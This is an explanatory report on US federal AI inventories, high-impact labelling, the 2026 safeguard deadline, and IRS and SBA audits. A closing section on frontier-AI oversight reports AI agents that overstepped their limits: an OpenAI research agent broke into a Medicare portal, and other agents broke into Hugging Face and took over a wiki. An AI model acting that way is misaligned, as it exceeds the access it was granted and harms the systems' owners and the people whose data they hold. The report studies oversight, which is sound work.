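Bulk certification is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, since the public would learn little from 30 entries about drafting letters, but it makes the main total a poor guide to how many officials use AI. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the main agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. Agencies still listed some of these tools individually, and Government Executive counted 102 entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot. Bulk certification probably made the 2025 total smaller than it would have been under the old rules, while the new rule on research made it larger.

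Agencies must still list a common tool individually if they use it in a high-impact way. This depends on someone noticing that a familiar tool is being used for something more serious. For example, the 20 common uses include summarising an interview, but the list does not distinguish between an interview with a journalist and one with an asylum seeker.

### Which uses kept the label

The number of uses in the risk categories rose from 351 in 2024 to 445 in 2025, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of the fall came from NASA, which added hundreds of research projects and almost no high-impact uses. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, nearly half.

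Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries from 2024 to 2025 by agency and name, which gives a better view of how the new memo changed agencies' decisions. Of those that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact in 2025 and 32 lost their label. Eight others became high-impact for the first time, including some involving medical diagnosis and healthcare billing.

About 85% of the matched risky uses stayed in the category, which suggests that most agencies did not take the new memo as permission to drop the label. But nine of the 32 uses that lost it were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, including one that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. For more than half of these 32 uses, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

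The matched entries include only 207 of the 351 risky uses from 2024. Agencies may have renamed, retired or left out the other 144, but it is hard to tell which because many entries lack a permanent identification number. Most of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025 also have no match in 2024, so the comparison shows little about how agencies classified new systems. Agencies could also revise their lists later, and FedScoop reported that several changed their labels around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards.

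The 2025 inventory put 110 uses in a new category for those that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. If agencies had labeled all of them high-impact, the high-impact share would have been 15.4%, not far below the 2024 figure. Many of these decisions were probably correct, since a presumption is only a starting point. But Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies ruled uses out by relying on the "principal basis" test, which she considers "extremely narrow".

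Agencies may also read the test more narrowly than OMB wrote it. Both memos refer to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. For example, a fraud score and an investigator's report could both be main grounds for stopping someone's benefits. An agency that asks only whether the score was the most important reason is using a narrower test than the one in the memos.

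### A worked example: software that scores job applicants

Suppose a federal agency receives 400 applications for one job. Software scores each applicant out of 100 using the agency's crediting plan, which sets how many points each kind of experience is worth. The 15 highest-scoring applicants go to the hiring manager.

Under M-24-10, this software was rights-impacting unless the chief AI officer ruled it out. Screening job applicants was on the list, and the scores obviously had a significant influence on who got an interview. Under M-25-21, the answer depends more on what officials do with the scores:

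- If they read only the top 15 applications, the score is the only reason for rejecting the other 385 people, and the software is high-impact.
- If an official looks through all 400 scores and signs the list without opening the applications, the software is still high-impact, because the signature adds no independent reason for the decisions.
- If an official reads every application, checks each score against the plan and records their own reasons, the agency can argue that the score is not a principal basis.

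The third argument comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal staffing. In a memo titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (27 August 2026), OPM director Scott Kupor urged agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring. OPM argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

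OPM agrees with OMB that human oversight alone does not remove the high-impact label. It calls the test "functional, not formal", so agencies should look at what justifies a decision, not who signs it. For scoring software, the official must be able to trace each score to the crediting plan and the applicant's answers, and should be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If the official cannot check how the software produced a score, the agency should treat the software as high-impact, even if a person certifies the result. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but each agency remains responsible for its own decision.

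OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too cautious. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies too often assumed any AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring took an average of 87 days, against a target of 80. Starr argued that a personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency get most of the benefits. His example was AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who then considers the whole application.

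That example is easier to defend than scoring, because an official who sees highlighted lines still has to judge how good the applicant is, whereas a score is already a judgement of the applicant.

Independent review is also slow. At ten minutes for each of the 400 applications, the official would need about 67 hours, and the software would save little time. At one minute each, the review would take less than seven hours, but the official would probably be approving most scores without properly checking them. An agency therefore has a reason to describe a quick check as an independent review. OPM makes this easier by letting officials review how a score was derived "in summary form" and by supplying template wording for deciding that a use is not high-impact.

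### A tool can shape a decision without being its main ground

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part of OPM's reasoning. He argued that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). One of his examples was software that assesses and summarises applicants and makes recommendations about them. OPM generally doesn't consider such software high-impact if officials do their own review.

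The disagreement is partly about the difference between what justifies a decision and what causes it. Suppose an official sees that the software scored an applicant 42 out of 100, then reads the application carefully and writes down good reasons for rejecting it. The official might have found equally good reasons to offer an interview if the score had been 78. The written record would pass OPM's test in both cases, even though the software had changed the outcome. In M-24-10, OMB warned agencies about automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions and overlook evidence against them.

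An agency could measure this effect by asking officials to assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then comparing their decisions with those of officials who saw them. OPM tells agencies to check samples of AI-assisted résumé screening for accuracy but does not ask for a blind comparison.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which she said is much easier to decide. Her criticism also applies to the 2024 definition, although the wider presumption in that memo reduced the problem.

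Friedler's question would be easier to answer consistently, but it would cover many more tools, including Starr's résumé highlighter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work the safeguards require, especially in agencies whose chief AI officer already has another job. Both OPM and Anex-Ries point out that the high-impact label does not stop an agency from using a tool.

Applicants also keep some protection when software is not high-impact. According to OPM, agencies must still check that their assessments are relevant to the job, that disabled applicants can use the system, and that veterans get the legally required preference. They must also let applicants they find ineligible ask for reconsideration. But they do not have to complete an AI impact assessment before using the software or follow OMB's rules on monitoring it for harm.

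## The April 2026 deadline for federal safeguards

Agencies must apply safeguards to any use of AI they label high-impact. OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, gave them a year to do this for systems already in use or stop using them. By the deadline, 3 April 2026, some agencies had finished, others had changed how they described their systems, and at least five large departments had published no update.

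Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The share without any safeguards could be lower, because the figure includes uses missing only one answer and an agency might have tested a system without recording it. Agencies were also due to publish these entries in January, more than two months before the safeguards had to be in place. But so close to the deadline, the public could not tell whether most of these high-impact uses were ready for it.

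### The seven safeguards

OMB calls the safeguards minimum risk management practices. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. Test the system before using it, under conditions like those it will face. If the agency cannot see a supplier's code or model, it must test from outside, for example by entering sample cases and checking the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, benefits, costs, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
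3. Monitor the system for falling performance, security problems and harm to people's rights.
4. Train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Keep people in charge of it and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe to prevent serious harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

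To test a model that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, the agency might run it on old claims whose outcomes are known and count how many honest people it flags. The agency would then repeat the check every few months, teach investigators what a flag does and does not mean, and make sure a claimant whose payments stop can quickly reach someone with the power to restart them.

The 2024 rules went further in some respects. Langevin points out that they required agencies to notify the public in plain language, look for and reduce discrimination, and let people opt out of some AI decisions. M-25-21 does not require such notice, which weakens the sixth safeguard, because people are unlikely to appeal against an AI system they do not know about.

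The public also sees little of the work. The inventory form has nine questions about safeguards, seven of them multiple choice, according to OMB's reporting instructions. An agency can answer that it has tested a system without publishing the results. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, so agencies are still largely reporting on themselves.

### Pilots, waivers and other ways out

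An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply. But it can avoid some or all of the safeguards and still continue the use.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency must publish | Which safeguards still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing if OMB presumes the use to be high-impact | A summary and justification, if OMB presumes the use to be high-impact | None of the seven |
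| Run the system as a pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | An inventory entry showing that it is a pilot | Those that are practicable |
| Grant a waiver | The chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | A summary and justification | All except those waived |
| Retire the system | The agency | One more inventory entry, marked as retired | None, because nobody is using it |

A waiver excuses one system from one or more safeguards. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year. An agency must publish how many safeguards it has waived for a system even when it keeps that system off its public list.

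A pilot needs much less paperwork. It must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no maximum for either. People should be able to opt in or out when possible.

This gives an agency short of time a reason to avoid waivers, and very few seem to exist. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described only one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver. Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories, although M-25-21 requires an agency with none to say so publicly.

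### How agencies responded

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers and updated inventories fall into four groups, and some agencies belong in more than one.

| Response | Agency | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the safeguards, or most of them | Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed uses |
| | Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
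| | NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, but with two gaps |
| | State | Completed some safeguards for two uses, with no information on appeals |
| Relabelled a system | Energy | Decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were not high-impact |
| | Environmental Protection | Decided the same about a records management system |
| Moved a system back or retired it | Veterans Affairs | Moved four deployed uses to pre-deployment or retired them |
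| | State | Retired one pilot |
| Published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply to FedScoop either |

Veterans Affairs did by far the most work. Its 90 uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams, where missing a tumour could be fatal. The department has nearly half of the government's high-impact uses, and its previous inventory had no sections on safeguards, so its update alone must have reduced Brookings' 85% considerably. It had not fully deployed most of its other high-impact uses, so it did not need to report safeguards for them.

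Official statements did not always match the inventories. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and nobody had completed an independent review. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, said it had not had to stop any AI for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not check which ones needed safeguards.

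The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, which is what the deadline was supposed to achieve. But the department's earlier inventory had not shown risk levels, so it is hard to tell how many risky systems it stopped.

The relabelling may well have been correct. The two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory are general assistants, and in most uses their output is unlikely to be a principal basis for a decision about anyone. The Environmental Protection Agency still had one deployed high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements, and said it was checking the status of its systems.

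Changes like these make compliance rates misleading. Suppose a department has 40 deployed high-impact uses and full safeguards for 16 of them:

16 ÷ 40 = 40%

It then decides that eight of the unfinished uses are not high-impact, turns another eight into pilots and retires four:

16 ÷ 20 = 80%

The department has doubled its compliance rate without adding any safeguards. Retiring the four systems protects people, but the other 16 could be running as before.

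Agencies also had more than a year to prepare, since many of the safeguards date from the March 2024 memo, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out. Homeland Security had a better excuse than most because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings was not persuaded, because officials had known the date well in advance.

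### Homeland Security's July revision

Homeland Security published its update in July 2026, more than three months late. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and generally filled in the sections on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It also changed several entries, often without explanation.

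In January, Customs and Border Protection labelled a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity high-impact and answered the questions about its safeguards. In July it changed the label to "presumed high-impact but determined not" and erased the answers. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

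The form requires those answers only for high-impact uses, so the agency was allowed to leave them blank. But it did not have to delete them, and the Energy Department left them in for its Los Alamos tool. The missing reason is a more serious problem because M-25-21 tells agencies to publish a justification for each decision of this kind. Homeland Security did give one for another tool, which searches visa applicants' data and uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the results were not a principal basis for any decision, which readers can at least examine and dispute.

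Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified its licence plate reader from deployed to pilot. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, and ICE had answered "in-progress" to every question about its safeguards. It deleted those answers and did not explain the reclassification. OMB presumes that tracking private vehicles over time is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision, and it describes the exemption as covering pilots of a "proposed" use. That wording does not easily fit a tool that agents had already been using for months. Drivers also have no obvious way to opt out of having their plates read.

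The third entry, for a real-time translation tool that officers use in immigration interviews, became more informative. ICE changed the tool's status from pre-deployment to deployed. It also named the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, which Bowman considered a good disclosure. But the entry gave a start date of June 2025, so the tool had been in use for about a year before the inventory showed it. The date can also mark the start of a pilot, so ICE may have begun with a limited trial. Even then, the January entry was wrong, because "pre-deployment" means that an agency is still developing or buying a system. A mistranslated answer could damage someone's asylum claim, but until July a lawyer reading the inventory would have concluded that the tool was not yet in use.

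ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019. The software scored people from one to five while they lived in the community awaiting the end of their immigration cases. A higher score meant a higher predicted risk that the person would abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended, and noted that similar predictions had caused major controversies in other countries.

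The deadline is more likely to have helped end this system than any other. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detention-related risk assessments of foreign nationals, and an agency would need good evidence that such a score was accurate and fair. But ICE gave no reason for retiring the system. The software might have performed badly, or ICE might have changed its policy, run out of money or bought a replacement.

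Homeland Security made one change in the other direction, moving an airport security tool called Answer Engine into the high-impact category. The department described the safeguards but marked appeals as "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from flying.

### What an unexplained change can show

Homeland Security gave no reason for changing the entry, but a saved copy of the January inventory shows that the department now describes the licence plate reader differently and no longer publishes anything about the tool's safeguards. If agents were fully using the tool between April and July while its safeguards were unfinished, the department broke OMB's rule. Anex-Ries asked what had happened during those months to the uses that previously had no information about safeguards.

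The change in the inventory does not show whether ICE's use of the tool changed. ICE may have cut the tool back to a few offices, in which case the new label is accurate and fewer drivers are affected. The tool may have been a small trial all along, listed wrongly in January. Or agents may be using it as widely as before under a label that requires less work. The number of users, locations and searches before and after the change would show which explanation is right, but the inventory form does not collect those figures.

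The timing suggests that the deadline influenced some of these decisions, but does not show whether the influence was good or bad. Officials facing a deadline might examine an entry properly for the first time and correct it, or they might look for a label that lets them avoid the work.

Deleted entries are even harder to interpret. The department removed AskTSA from its inventory, where it had been listed as a tool that had sorted passengers' questions and summarised their concerns for staff since December 2024. OMB instructs agencies to keep discontinued uses in the next inventory and mark them as retired. Agencies can delete entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, but without a note, readers cannot tell whether AskTSA has ended, become part of a bulk certification or been deleted by mistake.

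An unchanged entry can also leave important questions open. ICE agents use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Homeland Security disclosed that ICE did not own the models behind the app and had not trained, tested or evaluated them. The supplier or another agency may have tested them. But OMB expects an agency without access to a model to test it from outside, so ICE should still know how often the app identifies the wrong person.

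### The audit of the tax agency

Auditors can examine systems that agencies leave off their public lists. On 24 March 2026, ten days before the deadline, GAO published an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's internal list had grown from ten uses of AI in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and the agency could keep 65 of those 126 off its public list.

OMB's instructions let agencies withhold sensitive details, but not to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or anything embarrassing. Outsiders cannot easily tell why an agency withheld something, but GAO could because it had the internal list.

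GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries on that list. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth did not show whether the AI was active or what stage it had reached. The IRSLISTED three uses of one model in a single entry. It had built the model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units then adopted it to look for people who had underpaid their tax. GAO wanted separate entries because a model that works for one group of taxpayers may not work for another. IRS officials disagreed because all three uses had a similar goal.

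Some systems were missing altogether. GAO's 2023 audit had mainly checked the entries that agencies supplied, but this time the auditors also looked for systems that the IRS had left out. They found that the list omitted several tools that criminal investigators had for gathering information online to build cases. It also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. The officials responsible knew that the IRS had rules for AI but not that the rules applied to systems run by contractors.

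This gap could be large. About 80% of the listed uses involved contractors, and the IRS had not searched thousands of contract documents for others. An official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The agency's inventory also listed contract software it had that used AI to search the full text.

Staff losses made all of this harder to fix. The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. The team that maintained the inventory and oversaw AI lost more than three quarters of its employees and contractors. It stopped checking the quality of entries and began accepting partial ones, because officials preferred an incomplete entry to none. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended its central reviews of AI, citing changes in federal guidance.

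The IRS still planned to use more AI. It had not identified which skills it lacked, and a hiring freeze prevented it from using a special authority to hire data scientists quickly. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy AI systems without enough staff to ensure they were used responsibly.

The agency agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included planning for the skills it needs and checking every inventory entry. By February 2026 it had brought back expert reviews for high-impact uses. Its criminal investigators planned to add seven uses to the internal list.

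### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, had much less AI than the IRS and a worse record of reporting it. According to GAO, the SBA published its first inventory in March 2026. Stanford researchers had earlier counted the SBA among the agencies that responded to their findings with a list or an explanation, so it had presumably posted an explanation rather than a list. Officials told GAO that, because of staff turnover and missing records, they could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories.

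The agency did have AI to report. By 2021 it was using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans, and an unpublished list from 2024 contained 21 uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Officials said that by March 2025 they had ended, paused or never deployed each of the 21. That month the SBA paused its AI while it reviewed its policies, and it later allowed seven pilots and early projects. Its first inventory listed seven uses, none high-impact. Officials described them as "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026).

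The SBA's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, then found a system missing from the inventory. In January 2026 the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact but managers said it was not, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

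The inspector general has the stronger case, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services. A flag can be the main reason for opening an investigation, which is a serious matter for a small business owner. That holds even if, as managers could argue, investigators use flags only to decide where to look and then make up their own minds. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* warns that such tools can wrongly flag legitimate activity if they are trained on poor data. In California, a similar exercise stopped payments on more than 600,000 legitimate unemployment claims.

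Even if the managers were right about the label, the pilot belonged in the inventory because OMB's instructions cover pilots whatever their risk. If the inspector general was right, the pilot exemption could still have excused the SBA from the full safeguards, provided the project stayed small and the chief AI officer had certified it. The project may not have stayed small, since the agency announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler said the software would support criminal enforcement and help recover stolen money (SBA, 2026).

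The inspector general also found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board or finished its AI strategy. The agency agreed to all six recommendations, including creating a process for recording every use of AI and improving how it identifies the high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations when managers provide evidence that they have carried them out. In May, a House committee had advanced a bill to require the SBA to report on its AI every year.

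### Staff cuts and the next inventory

Human oversight is one of the seven safeguards, and under OPM's hiring memo, an official's independent review can also keep a system out of the high-impact category. Both require enough staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Agriculture Department doubted the department could maintain human oversight with its reduced workforce. If officials don't have time for a real review, the agency should treat the system as high-impact. The system would then need testing, monitoring and appeals, which also take staff.

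OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory by early December. It had issued the previous year's by August 2025, when the IRS started asking its offices for updates. For that inventory, agencies had to submit their lists by 22 December and publish them by 28 January. Agencies can start without new instructions because the 2022 law and M-25-21 both require an inventory every year. But late guidance delayed the first inventories, and it would leave agencies less time to find missing systems.

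If OMB keeps its current rules, the Hurricane Score should appear once more, marked as retired. The SBA's fraud pilot should appear for the first time, unless the agency has a valid reason to withhold it. By late January 2027 the licence plate reader will have been in use for about 16 months, and ICE will have to decide whether it can still call the reader a pilot.

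## What the record predicts for oversight of far more capable AI

Most of the systems on government inventories are fairly simple, and some are more than a decade old. Governments now also want to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which a small number of companies build. Governments struggled to keep track of their own fraud scores and chatbots. Parts of the argument that they will therefore do even worse with frontier AI hold up well, but the argument is weaker than it looks.

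### The argument and its weak points

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Governments struggled to list and assess fairly simple systems that they owned.
2. The causes were poor definitions, reluctant disclosure, a lack of capacity and weak follow-through.
3. These problems will be at least as bad for far more capable AI that companies build.
4. Governments will therefore struggle more to oversee that AI.

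The evidence that governments struggled is solid but uneven. California's agencies at first reported no high-risk systems, while all 70 Dutch bodies answered the Court of Audit's 2024 survey. Contractors had built or ran many of these systems, so governments didn't fully own them. This strengthens the argument, because agencies often knew least about systems built by others.

It is harder to establish why agencies did poorly. They rarely faced a penalty for a bad inventory, and few people outside government read the inventories. If agencies did poorly mainly because nobody important was paying attention, the record is a poor guide to frontier AI, which already has governments' attention. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that 22 countries signed a joint statement in September 2026 calling for global oversight of AI.

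The biggest weakness is in the third step, which treats listing and assessing as one problem. A government may find it easy to name every frontier model, because few companies can afford to build one, and very hard to find out what each model can do. Suppose it lists every model, rates 70% of them correctly and properly assesses 40% of those:

1.00 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

The hypothetical government that found only 80% of its risky systems still assessed about 34% of them properly. A government with a complete list can therefore have worse oversight than one with an incomplete list.

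Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion only applies to governments that use the same methods as before.

### Three views of what happens next

Pessimists expect self-reported disclosure to fail again because the incentives are the same or worse. The Dutch Court of Audit warned that agencies have a reason to rate their own systems as low-risk, since a high rating means more work. A company that reports a serious risk may have to delay a product while its rivals release theirs. It also knows far more about its models than any regulator does, which gives it more freedom to choose what to disclose. Copeland and Glaberson, the critics of California's law, would add that disclosure schemes accept the technology from the start.

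Other people expect central rules, repetition and outside checks to improve the results, as they often have. British public bodies published far more records once their standard became compulsory, and large US agencies complied much better with the 2024 rules than with an earlier order. Langevin regards inconsistent implementation as a structural problem that spans administrations, which suggests that agencies need staff and common procedures more than another policy. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), Sanders and Schneier call for compulsory impact assessments with public comment, and for agencies to be required to respond to the comments before they use AI for something sensitive. But a compulsory rule may not be enough, since Canadian departments were slow to publish assessments under one.

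The third view is that agency inventories are the wrong comparison. Stanford's researchers had to look for inventories at 220 agencies, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, describes that assessment. Outsiders can also test a public model directly, but nobody outside the Dutch police could run the force's crime forecasts.

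This is a good argument about developers, but it covers less than it seems to. Companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Anyone can download and run models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even if only five companies mattered, millions of people and organisations would still use their models for different things.

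### An agent has no fixed use to list

An inventory entry usually describes what a system is for. This works for a tool that scores parole risk but works badly for an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and deciding for itself what to do next.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company's researchers. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

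Suppose OpenAI had registered this agent the day before. The entry might have read "researches public spending on medicine", which would have been true. Almost any of the schemes in use would have classed the agent as low-risk, because its research did not inform a decision about anyone. California excluded two traffic research tools for much the same reason.

A more useful entry would state whether an agent has internet access, which data it can read, whether it can run code, and which actions need a person's approval. Information Age reports that the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which would have been worth knowing in advance. But a list of permissions doesn't cover everything an agent can do. The Medicare agent found a way into the portal's internal files, though nobody had given it access to them.

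US federal agencies have already faced a mild version of this problem with chatbots, which is one reason they can now certify common office tools in bulk.

### The European Union's database

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies as well as public bodies, creates a database of high-risk systems. It covers systems intended for listed purposes such as hiring, marking exams, judging eligibility for benefits, policing and border control. Registration works as follows:

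- Before selling a system or putting it into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must register it. The entry covers the system's intended purpose, the data it uses, how it broadly works and where in the EU it is available.
- Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system and summarise their assessment of its effects on people's rights.
- The public can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and national authorities can see.
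- If a provider decides that a system for a listed purpose is not high-risk after all, it must still register the system and give its reason. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in 2025, but EU lawmakers kept it.

Providers still rate their own systems, so the incentive that worried the Dutch auditors remains. But anyone can look up the public entries for systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. California offered this only for the seven systems that agencies reported and then withdrew. Under the law, a company that fails to register a high-risk system can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

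EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone the duty to register from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether companies will comply. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Because the database depends on a system's intended purpose, it doesn't fit general-purpose agents well. Under separate rules in the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the Commission, which is supposed to publish a list of those models. That list should be short and fairly easy to complete, but it won't show what people use the models for.

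### Anthropic's judgement of its own threshold

A clear definition can also fail if the organisation that applies it has room to choose the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own AI. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of that research is a plausible cause.

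In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from Anthropic's data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

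METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores that autumn, Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a measurement this rough, a company can honestly place itself above or below 2. US agencies have similar freedom when they decide whether software is a principal basis for a decision.

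Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, but the public did not see the company's doubts about it. On 10 November, less than three months after publishing the report, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had also needed correction. METR (2026) agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative.

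Anthropic's case is unusually informative because an outsider could compare the private and public versions of its self-assessment. But Anthropic chose to allow METR's review, and companies that refuse such reviews may be less candid, so the case could easily make the industry look better than it is.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Information Age compiled a timeline of the Medicare incident from documents released to the Australian parliament. The table counts the days from the breach.

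| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff found the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
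| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He called it unacceptable and criticised OpenAI for the delay and for sending the news to a general mailbox.

OpenAI did not record the incident until 54 of the 92 days had passed. Its staff found it during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A law requiring companies to report incidents within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the first 54. Government agencies likewise failed to report systems that nobody had told their head office about.

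OpenAI seems to have been slow to notice another incident. When one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI did not realise until after the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

A third incident looks more like reluctance to report than failure to notice. A group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Better monitoring helps a company that doesn't notice incidents, but getting a company to disclose what it already knows takes a legal duty to report, backed by a penalty.

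Developers do sometimes volunteer bad news. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had for eleven months overlooked a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He assumes that it has not left out the worst, which readers of the public report cannot check.

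### Who has the skill and access to check

Frontier developers employ many of the experts that agencies could not hire, so they should be better able to assess their own systems. A shortage of experts is more of a problem for the people checking those developers.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up.

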